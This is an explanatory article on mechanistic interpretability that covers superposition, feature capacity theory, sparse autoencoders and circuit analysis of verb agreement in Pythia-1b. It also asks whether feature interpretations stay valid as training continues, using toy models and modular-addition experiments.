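# Competition between features during neural network training, and whether interpretations stay valid

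## What a feature is and what an interpretation claims

A neural network computes its output using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps that lower a measure of error. The people who train the network choose the data and the error measure, but they do not choose what each part of the network does. In mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research, researchers try to work this out afterwards by examining the weights and the network's internal states. Their results are usually labels on parts, such as "this neuron responds to plural nouns" or "this group of components picks the verb."

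Such labels describe a network at one moment. A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, for instance to make the model follow instructions. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training, and many interpretations are based on a single checkpoint. But a network has limited capacity, and several lines of research describe competition for that capacity among the properties it represents. If the competition continues after someone has labelled the parts, the labels may go out of date, depending on exactly what they mean.

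### Activations, neurons and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. For each token of the input, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, and every layer adds something to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. If $h_{\ell-1}$ is the vector on entering layer $\ell$, the vector on leaving it is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell .$$

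The term $a_\ell$ comes from attention, which copies information between token positions through several parallel attention heads. The term $m_\ell$ comes from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one position at a time. The MLP multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a fixed nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by another matrix. The numbers between the two matrices are its neurons. An activation is the value that a neuron, or a whole vector, has for a particular input. Pythia-1b, a small open model with public checkpoints, has 16 layers, a residual stream of 2,048 numbers and 8,192 neurons in each MLP.

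It makes sense to ask what an individual neuron does, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. That reason doesn't apply to individual coordinates of the residual stream. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with word embeddings, the vectors that represent words at a network's input. One can multiply those vectors by an invertible matrix and undo the multiplication in the next set of weights. The model then behaves identically, even though every coordinate means something different.

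### Features as directions

For this reason researchers usually look for directions. A feature is a property of the input that the model itself represents, such as "is plural" or "is in French", and the working assumption is that each feature $i$ has its own direction $w_i$ in activation space. The activation vector is then approximately a weighted sum,

$$h \approx \sum_i f_i\, w_i ,$$

where $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ on this input. One reads a feature by taking the dot product of $h$ with its direction, and strengthens it by adding more of that direction to $h$.

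This assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, has decent support and known exceptions. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats it as an approximation that holds in some settings. Simple linear classifiers can detect many properties from a model's activations, and adding a single direction to those activations often changes the model's behaviour in the expected way. But days of the week and months of the year appear to lie on circles, which need two dimensions. Researchers also define "feature" differently. Elhage and colleagues weighed three definitions without committing to any, while Barez and colleagues also require that a feature be causally relevant to what the model does.

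### Three features in two dimensions

A space of $m$ dimensions holds at most $m$ directions at right angles to one another. Superposition means representing more than $m$ features, along directions that overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest example, which has three features in two dimensions. The features are represented by three arrows of length 1 that start from the same point, 120° apart, so the dot product of any two is $-\tfrac12$. Feature values are never negative in this example. The readout computes the dot product of the activation vector with each arrow and sets any negative result to zero, an operation called ReLU.

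Suppose only the first feature is present, with strength $t$. The three readings are $t$, $-t/2$ and $-t/2$. ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, so the reader recovers all three values exactly. If two features are present at strength $t$, the readings are $t/2$, $t/2$ and $-t$, and the reader finds the right pair but at half strength. If all three are present at equal strength, the arrows cancel and $h = 0$. An input with no features also gives $h = 0$, so no reader can tell the two cases apart.

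So the arrangement pays when features rarely coincide. If each feature appears on one input in a hundred, independently of the others, then about 3% of inputs contain exactly one of the three and only about 0.03% contain more. Elhage and colleagues showed that training really does find such arrangements, at least in small networks on synthetic data. Given five features and two dimensions, a network kept the two most important features and dropped the rest when the features were dense. When the features were sparse it stored extra ones at overlapping angles, and paid for them in interference. (The fraction of a dimension that a feature has to itself is its capacity.)

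### Polysemantic neurons

Superposition is easy to confuse with polysemanticity, the observation that one neuron responds to several unrelated things. Polysemanticity is very common. The forum post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* cites an attempt to have GPT-4 write short explanations of GPT-2's 307,000 neurons. The explanations captured more than half of the variance in activation for only 5,203 of them.

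Superposition would explain this, since a network with more features than neurons must use some neurons for several features, but there are other explanations. If two features each have their own neuron and both directions are rotated by 45°, each neuron responds to both features. The directions are still at right angles, so the features don't interfere, and rotating back gives each feature its own neuron again. The same post describes a four-neuron network trained to multiply two numbers, $x$ and $y$. It approximates the squares of $x+y$ and $x-y$ and subtracts one from the other, so its neurons respond to both inputs even though the problem has only two dimensions. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each explanation contributes in a trained language model. A neuron that responds to several features is therefore weak evidence that the network had too few neurons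 to give each feature its own.

### Sparse autoencoders, and why a latent may not be a feature

In a toy network the researcher can look up the feature directions. In a trained language model they are unknown, and the most common tool for estimating them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), also called a dictionary. It is a small separate network, trained on activations collected from one place in the model. Given an activation vector $h$, it computes

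$$z = \sigma(Uh + b), \qquad \hat h = Dz + c .$$

The encoder, $U$ and $b$, turns $h$ into a much longer list of numbers $z$. Each entry of $z$ is a latent. The function $\sigma$ helps to keep most latents at zero: ReLU removes negative values, while a stricter rule called TopK keeps only the $k$ largest. The decoder then rebuilds the activation. Column $d_i$ of $D$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$, the vector that this latent adds to the reconstruction $\hat h$ when it is active. In the standard version with ReLU, training minimises

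$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i| .$$

The squared term penalises poor reconstruction. The other term penalises total latent activity, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The decoder directions must keep length 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty without increasing sparsity, by shrinking every $z_i$ and lengthening every $d_i$ to compensate.

The reconstruction $\hat h = c + \sum_i z_i d_i$ has the same form as the sum over features given earlier, which is why researchers hope that latents match features. But the loss contains no term for what the model uses, and the researcher picks the number of latents in advance. Shi and colleagues note in their survey that the Gemma Scope team, which released a public collection of SAEs, warned that 30 million latents would not establish 30 million features. The survey also cites a control experiment in which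 SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

When feature directions overlap heavily, different sparse combinations can also produce the same activation, so good reconstruction does not single out one set of directions. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) concludes that without a known right answer, nobody can verify whether a latent is a genuine feature or an artefact of reconstruction. Many papers call latents "features" anyway. The distinction between latents and features matters here because a dictionary can change while the model stays the same.

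### Crosscoders, probes and circuits

A crosscoder extends the SAE to several sets of activations at once, which may come from different layers of one model, or from different models or checkpoints. For checkpoints, the encoder computes one shared list of latents $z$ from all of them together, and each checkpoint $s$ has its own decoder, $\hat h^{(s)} = D^{(s)} z + c^{(s)}$. A researcher can then compare the same latent's decoder direction at two points in training.

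A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on labelled examples to predict a property, which the researcher has chosen in advance, from a model's activations. A high score shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it, since even randomly initialised networks make many properties of their input linearly readable. A low score is also ambiguous, because the information may be present in a form that a linear classifier can't fully read. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features stored in opposite directions along a single line. The best linear reader explains half of the variance of each feature, however sparse they are, while a reader with a ReLU explains nearly all of it once the features are sparse enough.

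A circuit is the subset of a model's components and connections said to carry out a task. Researchers usually test a component's importance by ablation, which means removing the component, or replacing its activation with an average, and measuring how much worse the model performs.

### Four claims about one plural

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, studied how Pythia-1b chooses between "is" and "are" after openings such as "The keys to the cabinet", where the verb must agree with "keys". They make four kinds of claim about the model at its final checkpoint, each with its own evidence.

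The simplest claim is about what a unit fires on. Neuron 3793 in layer 5 had an average activation of 3.3 on plural nouns and about −0.1 on singular nouns and non-nouns. The test set contained 447 pairs of nouns and 144 other words, each placed after "The". These results support calling the neuron a plural detector for single words that follow "The".

An interpretation can also claim that a particular direction carries the property. Head 7 in layer 13 moves information, as a vector of 256 numbers, to the position where the model predicts the verb. Yao and colleagues searched that vector for a single direction that would switch the preferred verb when its value was swapped between the singular and plural versions of a sentence. Swapping the value along the direction they found moved the model's preference 71% of the way to its preference for the other sentence, while swapping the remaining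 255 dimensions moved it about 3% the opposite way. Such a claim holds for one location in the network. In the residual stream, the direction for grammatical number appeared to shift from layer to layer as successive MLPs wrote to the stream.

An interpretation can also claim what a unit causes downstream. The paper measured this with the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the correct and the incorrect verb, which averaged 3.48 in the intact model. Replacing the output of head 7 with its average cut this to 1.15. Replacing it with the output from the sentence with the opposite grammatical number cut it to −1.25, so the model preferred the wrong verb. The paper calls these tests necessity and sufficiency. Barez and colleagues recommend adding specificity, a check that the effect matches the claimed concept. That seems right to me, if only because a part whose removal breaks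 the whole model would also pass a test of necessity.

Neurons that fire in the same contexts can have different effects on the output, as two neurons in this model do. Neuron 1160 in layer 14 and neuron 2511 in layer 15 are both active at the verb position when the subject is plural and nearly silent when it is singular, so the label "plural neuron" fits both. But the layer-14 neuron promotes "are", while the layer-15 neuron suppresses the correct verb, and ablating neurons of its type slightly improves agreement. A latent's effect can also differ from what its activations suggest. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) describes a latent that fires strongly on tokens such as "primary" but fails to steer the model's text in any meaningful way, and makes the model repeat the word "school" when amplified strongly enough.

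The most ambitious claim is that the unit belongs to a particular algorithm. In the three-step algorithm proposed here, ten neurons at the subject register and amplify the plural, head 7 carries the information to the verb position, and eight neurons there adjust the choice of verb. Ablating this whole circuit removes 78% of the model's preference for the correct verb, or 73% on sentences from Wikipedia. The claim covers the order of the parts and their division of labour as well as their individual effects. It also depends the most on judgement. Yao and colleagues selected some of the neurons by hand, and they do not regard the circuit as complete, since another head and some neurons at the preposition also carry number.

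### What further training could change

The four claims rest on different evidence, so they can fail separately. At step 2,000 of 143,000, Pythia-1b already chose correctly on 99% of the test pairs, but head 7 of layer 13 was not yet among the five most influential heads. Two heads in layer 15 carried most of the information. The three-step outline could be true of both checkpoints even though the claim about head 7 of layer 13 is true only of the later one.

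What a neuron responds to can also stabilize long before its effect on the model's output does. In *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023) followed a neuron in Pythia-70M that distinguished German from English text early in training. Ablating it raised the model's error on German text by 0.4% at checkpoint 20 and by more than 10% at checkpoint 100. By checkpoint 100, an earlier claim that the neuron was unimportant would have been wrong, although the label "German detector" would still have been correct.

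The question is which of these claims remain true as training continues: what a unit fires on, which direction carries the property, what the unit causes, and which algorithm it belongs to. An apparent failure needs a further check before it counts against the claim. For example, a new dictionary trained on a later checkpoint may have different latents because the model has changed, or only because training a dictionary twice gives different results.

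## Capacity: what features compete for

A layer has a fixed number of dimensions, so its features compete for capacity, which is the share of a dimension each one gets. In 2022 two research groups worked out how training divides capacity in networks small enough to analyse completely. Others have since tried to extend the idea to neurons, whole subtasks, and networks whose features aren't known in advance.

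### Benefit against interference

In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, the input is already a list of $n$ feature values. Each value is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise random between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list $f$ into $m$ numbers and tries to rebuild it:

$$h = Wf, \qquad \hat f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

Column $w_i$ of $W$ is the direction of feature $i$. The loss is $\sum_i I_i (f_i - \hat f_i)^2$, where the importance $I_i$ sets how much an error on feature $i$ matters.

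Without the ReLU, the loss has two opposing terms. Representing another feature lowers the error on that feature, but any overlap with the others adds interference. Once the dimensions are full, the interference always outweighs the benefit, so the network represents only the $m$ most important features. The ReLU reduces this interference because negative overlap adds no error when a single feature is active, as with the three arrows at 120°. A negative bias $b$ does the same for small positive overlaps.

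Storing two features in opposite directions along one line, as in the example from Shi and colleagues, can substantially reduce error. Suppose that each feature independently equals 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. Storing only one feature and always reading the other as 0 gives an expected squared error of $p$. Storing both gives an error only when both are active and cancel, which happens with probability $p^2$ and adds a squared error of 1 for each feature, so the expected error is $2p^2$. Sharing the line gives a lower error whenever $p < \tfrac12$, and at $p = 0.1$ it cuts the error from 0.1 to 0.02.

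Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and one dimension, using ten networks for each combination of sparsity and relative importance. The feature whose importance they varied was either not represented, represented in the opposite direction to the other feature, or represented alone, with sharp boundaries between these outcomes. Calculating the loss of each arrangement by hand also gives sharp boundaries, because the arrangement with the lowest loss changes where two loss curves cross.

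### A formula and a budget

To turn this into a theory of allocation, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, defined the capacity of feature $i$ as

$$C_i = \frac{(w_i \cdot w_i)^2}{\sum_j (w_i \cdot w_j)^2}.$$

The sum runs over all features, including $i$ itself. If $w_i$ is at right angles to every other direction, only its own term is nonzero and $C_i = 1$. Any overlap enlarges the denominator and lowers $C_i$. A feature with $w_i = 0$ has zero capacity by convention. Two opposite vectors of equal length have a capacity of $\tfrac12$ each, and three equal-length vectors at 120° to each other have $1/(1+\tfrac14+\tfrac14) = \tfrac23$ each. Elhage and colleagues used the same quantity under the name "dimensionality".

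The capacities in an $m$-dimensional layer add up to at most $m$. Row $i$ of $W^\top W$ contains the overlaps $w_i \cdot w_j$, and when the row is scaled to length 1, the square of its $i$-th entry is $C_i$. The scaled rows lie in the row space of $W$, which has at most $m$ dimensions. For any unit vector in that subspace, the $i$-th entry is at most the length of the projection of the $i$-th coordinate unit vector onto the subspace. The squared lengths of these projections add up to the dimension of the subspace, so $\sum_i C_i \le m$. The three arrows at 120° reach this limit, since $3 \times \tfrac23 = 2$.

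When Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 400 identical features and 30 dimensions, the capacities clustered at a few fractions: $\tfrac12$ for opposite pairs, $\tfrac23$ for triangles, $\tfrac34$ for tetrahedra and $\tfrac25$ for pentagons. They also studied five features arranged as a pentagon in two dimensions, each active on 5% of inputs, and varied how often one of them was active. The other four directions moved away from that feature when it was active more often and towards it when it was active less often. Below a certain frequency, the pentagon collapsed into two opposite pairs and the network no longer represented the rare feature. These were separately trained networks rather than one network whose data changed partway through training, but changing one feature's frequency still changed the directions of the other four.

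Capacity depends only on lengths and angles, so rotating every direction together leaves all the capacities unchanged. A probe fitted before such a rotation could fail after it even though no feature's capacity had changed. Shi and colleagues add that $C_i$ describes only the geometry of the directions. It doesn't determine how accurately a decoder can read the feature, or whether the network uses it.

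### Equal marginal values

Suppose that $L(C_1,\dots,C_n)$ is the lowest loss the network can reach with a given division of capacity. Scherlis and colleagues assume that extra capacity never raises the loss, so the best network spends its whole budget. Finding the best division is then a constrained minimisation:

$$\min_{C_1,\dots,C_n} L(C_1,\dots,C_n) \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \le C_i \le 1, \quad \sum_i C_i = m .$$

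The marginal value of capacity to feature $i$ is $-\partial L/\partial C_i$, the rate at which the loss falls as the feature gets more room. At the best division there is a single number $\mu$ such that

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial C_i} \;\begin{cases} \le \mu & \text{if } C_i = 0,\\ = \mu & \text{if } 0 < C_i < 1,\\ \ge \mu & \text{if } C_i = 1. \end{cases}$$

When capacity is divided in the best way, all partly represented features have the same marginal value. If two of them differed, moving a little capacity from the lower to the higher would reduce the loss. A feature with a full dimension can have a higher marginal value because its capacity can't increase, and a feature with no capacity can have a lower one because its capacity can't decrease.

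Whether any feature ends up partly represented depends on how the marginal value of capacity changes as a feature gets more of it. If marginal value falls, moving capacity to the feature with the higher marginal value lowers that feature's marginal value and raises the other's. The transfer stops when the two are equal, often with both features' capacities between 0 and 1. If marginal value rises, each transfer makes the next more worthwhile, so capacity keeps moving until one feature has a whole dimension or the other has none, and superposition doesn't occur.

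This argument holds for any formula for $C_i$, as long as more capacity never hurts and the network can achieve every division of capacity within the budget.

### Why sparse features share

Scherlis and colleagues then solved one case exactly. The target is a weighted sum of squares, $y = \sum_i v_i f_i^2$, where $v_i$ is the importance of feature $i$ and the features $f_i$ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Each of the network's $m$ neurons squares its input, and the network adds up their outputs and a bias. Unlike the networks of Elhage and colleagues, which store and rebuild their input, this one has to compute something from it.

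The solution depends on kurtosis, which is $\kappa = E[f_i^4]$ for features scaled this way. Kurtosis is large when most of the variance comes from rare, large values, and a normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. A feature that is active with probability $p$, and uniformly distributed around zero when active, has $\kappa = 9/(5p)$, which is 9 if the feature is active on one input in five and 3 if it is active on three in five.

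If $s_i = \lVert w_i \rVert^2$, the expected loss is

$$(\kappa - 1)\sum_i (s_i - v_i)^2 \;+\; 2\sum_{i \ne j} (w_i \cdot w_j)^2 .$$

The first sum penalises a wrong coefficient on $f_i^2$. The second penalises products $f_i f_j$ that appear in the network's output but not in the target. Such a product is nonzero only when both features are active, so as features get sparser it matters less relative to a wrong coefficient. The second sum can also be written as $2\sum_i s_i^2 (1/C_i - 1)$, which means that all the interference enters through the capacities. After choosing the best $s_i$ for each capacity, the marginal value is

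$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial C_i} = 2\left(\frac{s_i}{C_i}\right)^2 = 2\left(\frac{(\kappa-1)\,v_i}{(\kappa-3)\,C_i + 2}\right)^2 .$$

When $\kappa > 3$, the denominator grows with $C_i$, so returns on capacity diminish and features can share dimensions. When $\kappa < 3$, the denominator shrinks as $C_i$ grows, so returns increase and each feature gets a whole dimension or none. When $\kappa = 3$, the marginal value of capacity depends only on the feature's importance.

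Intuitively, interference adds little to the loss when features are very sparse, so the best $s_i$ is close to $v_i$ even at a small capacity, and the first small amount of capacity gives most of the benefit. Interference adds much more when features are dense, so the best $s_i$ stays small until the feature has nearly a whole dimension to itself.

Equal marginal values mean that $s_i/C_i$ is the same for every partly represented feature. Call this shared value the threshold $\theta$, so that $\mu = 2\theta^2$. Solving for the capacity when $\kappa > 3$ gives

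$$C_i = \frac{1}{\kappa-3}\left(\frac{(\kappa-1)\,v_i}{\theta} - 2\right),$$

cut off at 0 and 1. A feature gets a full dimension once its importance reaches $\theta$, and nothing if its importance is below $2\theta/(\kappa-1)$. The threshold is whatever number makes the capacities add up to $m$.

### Three features, two dimensions

For example, three features called red, green and blue have importances 4, 2 and 1, a kurtosis of 9, and two dimensions to share. The formula becomes $C_i = (8v_i/\theta - 2)/6$. If red gets a full dimension, the capacities of green and blue must add up to 1, so $(24/\theta - 4)/6 = 1$ and $\theta = 2.4$. Red's importance is above 2.4, which confirms the assumption. Green has a capacity of 0.78 and blue has 0.22.

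Now raise blue's importance to 2. The condition becomes $(32/\theta - 4)/6 = 1$, so $\theta = 3.2$, and green and blue have 0.5 each. Green has lost more than a third of its capacity, although its own importance and frequency haven't changed. The same calculation for larger values gives:

| Blue's importance | Threshold $\theta$ | Red's capacity | Green's capacity | Blue's capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
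| 1 | 2.4 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 4.44 | 0.87 | 0.27 | 0.87 |

Red keeps its dimension until blue's importance passes 3, then starts to share too. If the kurtosis were below 3, red and green would each have a dimension and blue would have none until it became more important than green. Green would then lose its whole dimension at once.

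As long as red has a dimension to itself, green and blue share the one remaining line, so green's direction doesn't change. A neuron aligned with that line at first outputs 1.87 when green has a value of 1 and 0.53 when blue does. Once blue's importance is 2, the neuron outputs 1.6 for either. A claim about which direction carries green would still be true, but the label "green neuron" would have gone from mostly right to half right.

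The calculation compares the best network for one set of importances with the best network for another. It does not show that a network trained on the first task would reach the second solution if training continued.

### How general the result is

Scherlis and colleagues also trained networks with ReLU and GeLU (a smoothed ReLU) in place of squaring, and found the same overall pattern, in which capacity jumps between 0 and 1 for dense features and changes gradually for sparse ones. The storage networks of Elhage and colleagues fit this pattern less well, because their features stay at a capacity of about $\tfrac12$ over a wide range of settings. With six features in three dimensions, a feature could be orders of magnitude more important than the rest and still share its dimension.

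The two kinds of network also differ in which features overlap. When a layer uses all its capacity, its features fall into blocks, and features in different blocks don't overlap. In the quadratic model, all the partly represented features form one large block and share a single threshold, so a change to any of them shifts the rest. The storage networks tend to form many small blocks, such as pairs of features that point in opposite directions. A modest change to one feature in a pair would mainly affect its partner, and capacity can't move gradually between blocks because each block has to occupy a whole number of dimensions.

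In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) scaled the storage network up to 10,000 features, of which about 50 were active on a typical input. Although all the features were equally important and equally frequent, in narrow networks they split into two groups, one with directions of substantial length and one with directions of almost no length. Widening the network gave more features a direction, until at a critical width every feature had one. That width grows roughly as $\bar E \log(n/\bar E)$, where $n$ is the total number of features and $\bar E$ is the average number active. Below the critical width, the features without a direction account for much of the loss, and widening the network reduces the loss only slowly. Above it, the loss falls as one over the width. When the features differed in frequency, the more frequent ones took up more space and were more likely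 to have a direction.

In the quadratic model, importance determines which features lose capacity. The split among identical features can't be predicted from the data in this way, because nothing in the data distinguishes them. It must depend on the random initialization and the course of training.

Some evidence suggests that this regime matters for language models. According to *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), the loss of toy networks with strong superposition is close to a power law in width, whatever the feature frequencies are. With weak superposition, the loss follows the total frequency of the features left out. Shi and colleagues report that the same study fitted an exponent of 0.91 to open language models, where the toy theory predicts 1. But that comparison treats each token as a feature and covers only the final matrix that turns activations into token scores,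 so it can't establish what limits the intermediate layers.

### Neurons as the resource

Song, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Resource Model for Neural Scaling Laws*, treat neurons as a limited resource divided among subtasks. Their simplest network has one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons and learns the function $x^2$. The training objective is $\alpha$ times the task error plus penalties on the size of the weights. The penalties push unneeded weights to zero, while a larger $\alpha$ leads the network to use more neurons to reduce the error. The researchers counted a neuron as allocated if its activation varied noticeably across inputs. They varied $\alpha$ from 1 to 512, with 16 seeds at each value, and found that the error was roughly proportional to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of allocated neurons. For most of the other functions they tried, the error fell faster at first and then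 followed the same law, although $\sin^2(\pi x)$ was an exception. They don't know why the law holds. They tested whether the extra neurons act as independent copies whose errors average out, but the copies' errors were almost perfectly correlated.

They then trained a network to output both $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$, with different weights on the two errors. Each active neuron contributed to only one output. As $\alpha$ rose, both groups of neurons grew, and the ratio of their sizes stayed constant. They conjecture from this that widening a network multiplies the number of neurons for every subtask by the same factor.

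The constant ratio follows from the $1/N$ law if the allocation is optimal. Minimising $a/N_1 + b/N_2$ for a fixed total $N_1 + N_2$ gives $a/N_1^2 = b/N_2^2$, which is the equal-marginal-value condition applied to whole neurons. The ratio $N_1/N_2 = \sqrt{a/b}$ therefore doesn't depend on the total.

It's less clear that the experiment involves competition. Song and colleagues suggest that the network, with 1,000 neurons for such easy tasks, was too large for superposition to occur. If no neuron serves both outputs, the objective separates into two independent problems because the weight penalties add up, so learning $x_2^2$ takes nothing away from $x_1^2$. The ratio shows how many neurons are worth using for each subtask at a given penalty, but not what happens when there are too few neurons for both.

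Extending the model to language models requires more assumptions. Subtask losses have to add up, which for subtasks performed in sequence requires their errors to be independent. The number of allocated neurons and the network's depth both have to grow in proportion to its width. The number of parameters then grows as $N^3$, and the loss falls as the number of parameters to the power $-\tfrac13$. The measured exponent for Chinchilla, a family of language models from a 2022 scaling study, was $-0.34$. The match is striking because the derivation has no adjustable constants, but Song and colleagues concede that it "could be a pure coincidence". The model also compares finished networks of different sizes, so it doesn't predict whether particular neurons keep serving the same subtasks as one network continues training.

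### Counting effective features

In a trained language model nobody can calculate $C_i$, because the feature directions are unknown. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimate a single number for a whole layer instead, using a sparse autoencoder. Let $p_i$ be the share of latent $i$ in the total activation of all latents over a large set of inputs. The number of effective features is the exponential of the entropy of these shares, and dividing it by the number of neurons $N$ gives the degree of superposition:

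$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad \psi = \frac{F}{N} .$$

Four latents with equal shares give $F = 4$. If one latent has 97% of the activation and the other three have 1% each, $F$ is about 1.2. In one MLP layer of Pythia-70M, 21,000 latents were active at some point, but $F$ was 5,600. Bereska and colleagues interpret $F$ as the number of neurons the layer would need to carry the same features without interference. Under this interpretation, a layer with fewer than $F$ neurons compresses its features with some loss.

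In a check of the method on 100 toy networks with 20 features and 5 neurons, estimates from SAEs had a correlation of 0.94 with values calculated directly from the networks' weights. On a separate task, the feature count levelled off as the dictionary grew when the sparsity penalty was at least 0.1. With a penalty of 0.01 it kept rising, because the SAE kept dividing the same features into finer pieces. Too low a penalty can therefore make the number of features in the model appear to grow.

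The main experiment concerns adversarial training, in which a network trains on inputs altered to make it fail. Elhage and colleagues had predicted that robust networks would have less superposition, because attackers can exploit interference. In image classifiers, the effect depended on the network's capacity relative to the difficulty of the task. Adversarial training increased the number of effective features by up to a factor of two with two classes, but reduced it by up to 60% with ten. Single-layer networks with 8 hidden units lost features at every level of difficulty, while those with 512 units gained them even with ten classes. Bereska and colleagues call the regime in which networks gain features "abundance" and the one in which they lose them "scarcity".

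This is what one would expect if capacity were the constraint. A new demand adds features to a network with spare capacity but displaces some in a network with little. If the same holds when a single network continues training, labels should be more likely to stay valid in networks with spare capacity. The experiment doesn't test this, because it compares feature counts across separately trained networks, and a count can stay the same even if every feature is replaced.

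The measure also uses only how active the latents are and ignores their directions, so it can't detect overlap. Shi and colleagues therefore distinguish it from the capacities $C_i$, and warn that errors in recovering features could look like changes in allocation. For example, a fixed sparsity penalty has less effect on a network with larger activations, unless the activations are rescaled first, and a weak penalty can inflate the count. Some of the results also don't fit the two regimes neatly. On three-class tasks, mild adversarial training increased the number of features and stronger training reduced it, which Bereska and colleagues can't explain. They recommend comparing counts only between networks analysed with identical SAE settings.

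### Known features and best solutions

The allocation results all start from a list of features written by the researcher, and the clearest of them also require the features to be independent, which features of real text are not. When Elhage and colleagues made features occur together, their networks placed them at right angles if there was room, and close together if there wasn't. With still less room, the networks merged each pair into one direction that kept the sum and discarded the difference. Overlap between features that occur together can even help the network reconstruct both, so a feature with a low $C_i$ is not always poorly represented.

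The loss function also affects how features share neurons. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim in which 50 neurons had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. The network handled half the features and dropped the rest when it was trained on squared error. When it was trained on the fourth power of the error, it spread each feature over 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. Language models are trained on neither loss, so there is little reason to expect their threshold to be a kurtosis of 3.

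Dimensions may not be the resource that runs out. According to the theoretical results that Shi and colleagues survey, the number of sparse yes-or-no features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width $m$. But if a network of fixed depth and numerical precision must be able to compute any chosen list of "both of these are present" features, the length of that list can grow only about as fast as $m^2/\log m$. On this account, a network could have plenty of directions left but lack the weights to compute anything new along them. The toy models also treat capacity as fixed, whereas a network trained on a series of tasks may lose some of it.

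Training may not find the division of capacity that a theory identifies as best. Elhage and colleagues had to fit their two-dimensional networks several times and keep the solution with the lowest loss. For one set of figures, they trained 1,000 networks at each setting and showed only the best. Developers of a large language model usually have a single run, which may end in an arrangement that the theory would rule out. For instance, polysemantic neurons can arise even in networks with dimensions to spare.

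Even when training ends in a tidy arrangement, it can get there through sudden changes. In one toy network that Elhage and colleagues studied, every feature ended with a capacity of $\tfrac12$, paired with another feature pointing in the opposite direction. During training, individual features jumped between capacities and swapped places, and the loss dropped suddenly as they did. The features were equally important and equally sparse throughout, so one feature can gain capacity at another's expense without any change in the data.

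## Which representations and neurons win during training

Researchers have to follow training to find out which of several equally useful features a network ends up representing. They have described competition between whole strategies, such as copying an answer from the prompt and recalling it from the weights, but competition is easiest to follow in small networks where they can list all the candidates in advance.

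### Twenty-nine circles

In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained small networks on modular addition, in which sums wrap around like hours on a clock. With a modulus $p$ of 59, for example, 40 + 30 = 11. Each network looks up an embedding of 128 numbers for each of the two inputs, and an MLP with two hidden layers of 100 neurons turns the two embeddings into an answer. Training adjusts both the embeddings, which start out random, and the MLP.

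Networks trained on this task usually arrange the numbers in circles. The circle of frequency $k$ places the number $t$ at

$$\big(\cos(2\pi k t/p),\ \sin(2\pi k t/p)\big).$$

At frequency 1, the numbers run around the circle in order. At frequency 2, going from $t$ to $t+1$ covers $2/59$ of a turn. Because 59 is prime, every frequency gives the 59 numbers 59 different, evenly spaced positions. Adding $b$ rotates a number's position by the angle of $b$ at every frequency, so any frequency can represent addition. Frequency $59-k$ gives the mirror image of frequency $k$, which leaves 29 distinct circles.

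A random embedding contains all 29 faintly. To measure them, Ding and colleagues took the Fourier transform of the embedding vectors $E_t$,

$$F_k = \sum_{t=0}^{p-1} e^{-2\pi i k t/p}\, E_t ,$$

and called $\lVert F_k \rVert^2$ the signal of frequency $k$. The 29 signals start at similar values. Training then shrinks most of them almost to zero, and only three to five circles survive.

The task doesn't favour any of the 29 frequencies. In *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, Tian (2025) analysed a related two-layer network in which each neuron climbs towards a local maximum of an energy function early in training. For modular addition with an odd modulus, each frequency corresponds to a separate local maximum, and all the maxima have the same height. Which one a neuron reaches depends on where it starts.

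### Predicting the survivors

Ding and colleagues generated ten random embeddings and trained 50 networks from each, varying the MLP's starting weights and the split between training and test data. How often a frequency survived had a correlation of 0.85 with its starting signal.

To check that the signal itself mattered, they took the Fourier transform of a starting embedding, strengthened or weakened one arbitrary frequency, transformed back and trained as usual. The frequency survived in nearly every run if it was made much stronger than the average of the others, and rarely if it was made much weaker. They also built embeddings in which only two frequencies had an appreciable signal. The stronger one always survived, and the weaker one survived more often the closer it was in strength to the stronger. But sometimes a frequency that had started near zero grew back and survived too.

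The early change in a frequency's signal also predicts whether it survives, though the editing experiment is much stronger evidence. These networks used strong weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so all the signals fell at first. The frequencies whose signals fell more slowly over the first four steps were more likely to survive. A linear classifier given both the signal and its early change separated survivors from the rest with 83.8% accuracy. With three to five survivors out of 29, predicting that no frequency survives would be right 83% to 90% of the time, so the classifier's accuracy is informative only if Ding and colleagues balanced the two groups.

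### What is in short supply

More circles survived as Ding and colleagues increased the embedding size from 16 to 128. They compare this to an ecosystem in which more resources support more species.

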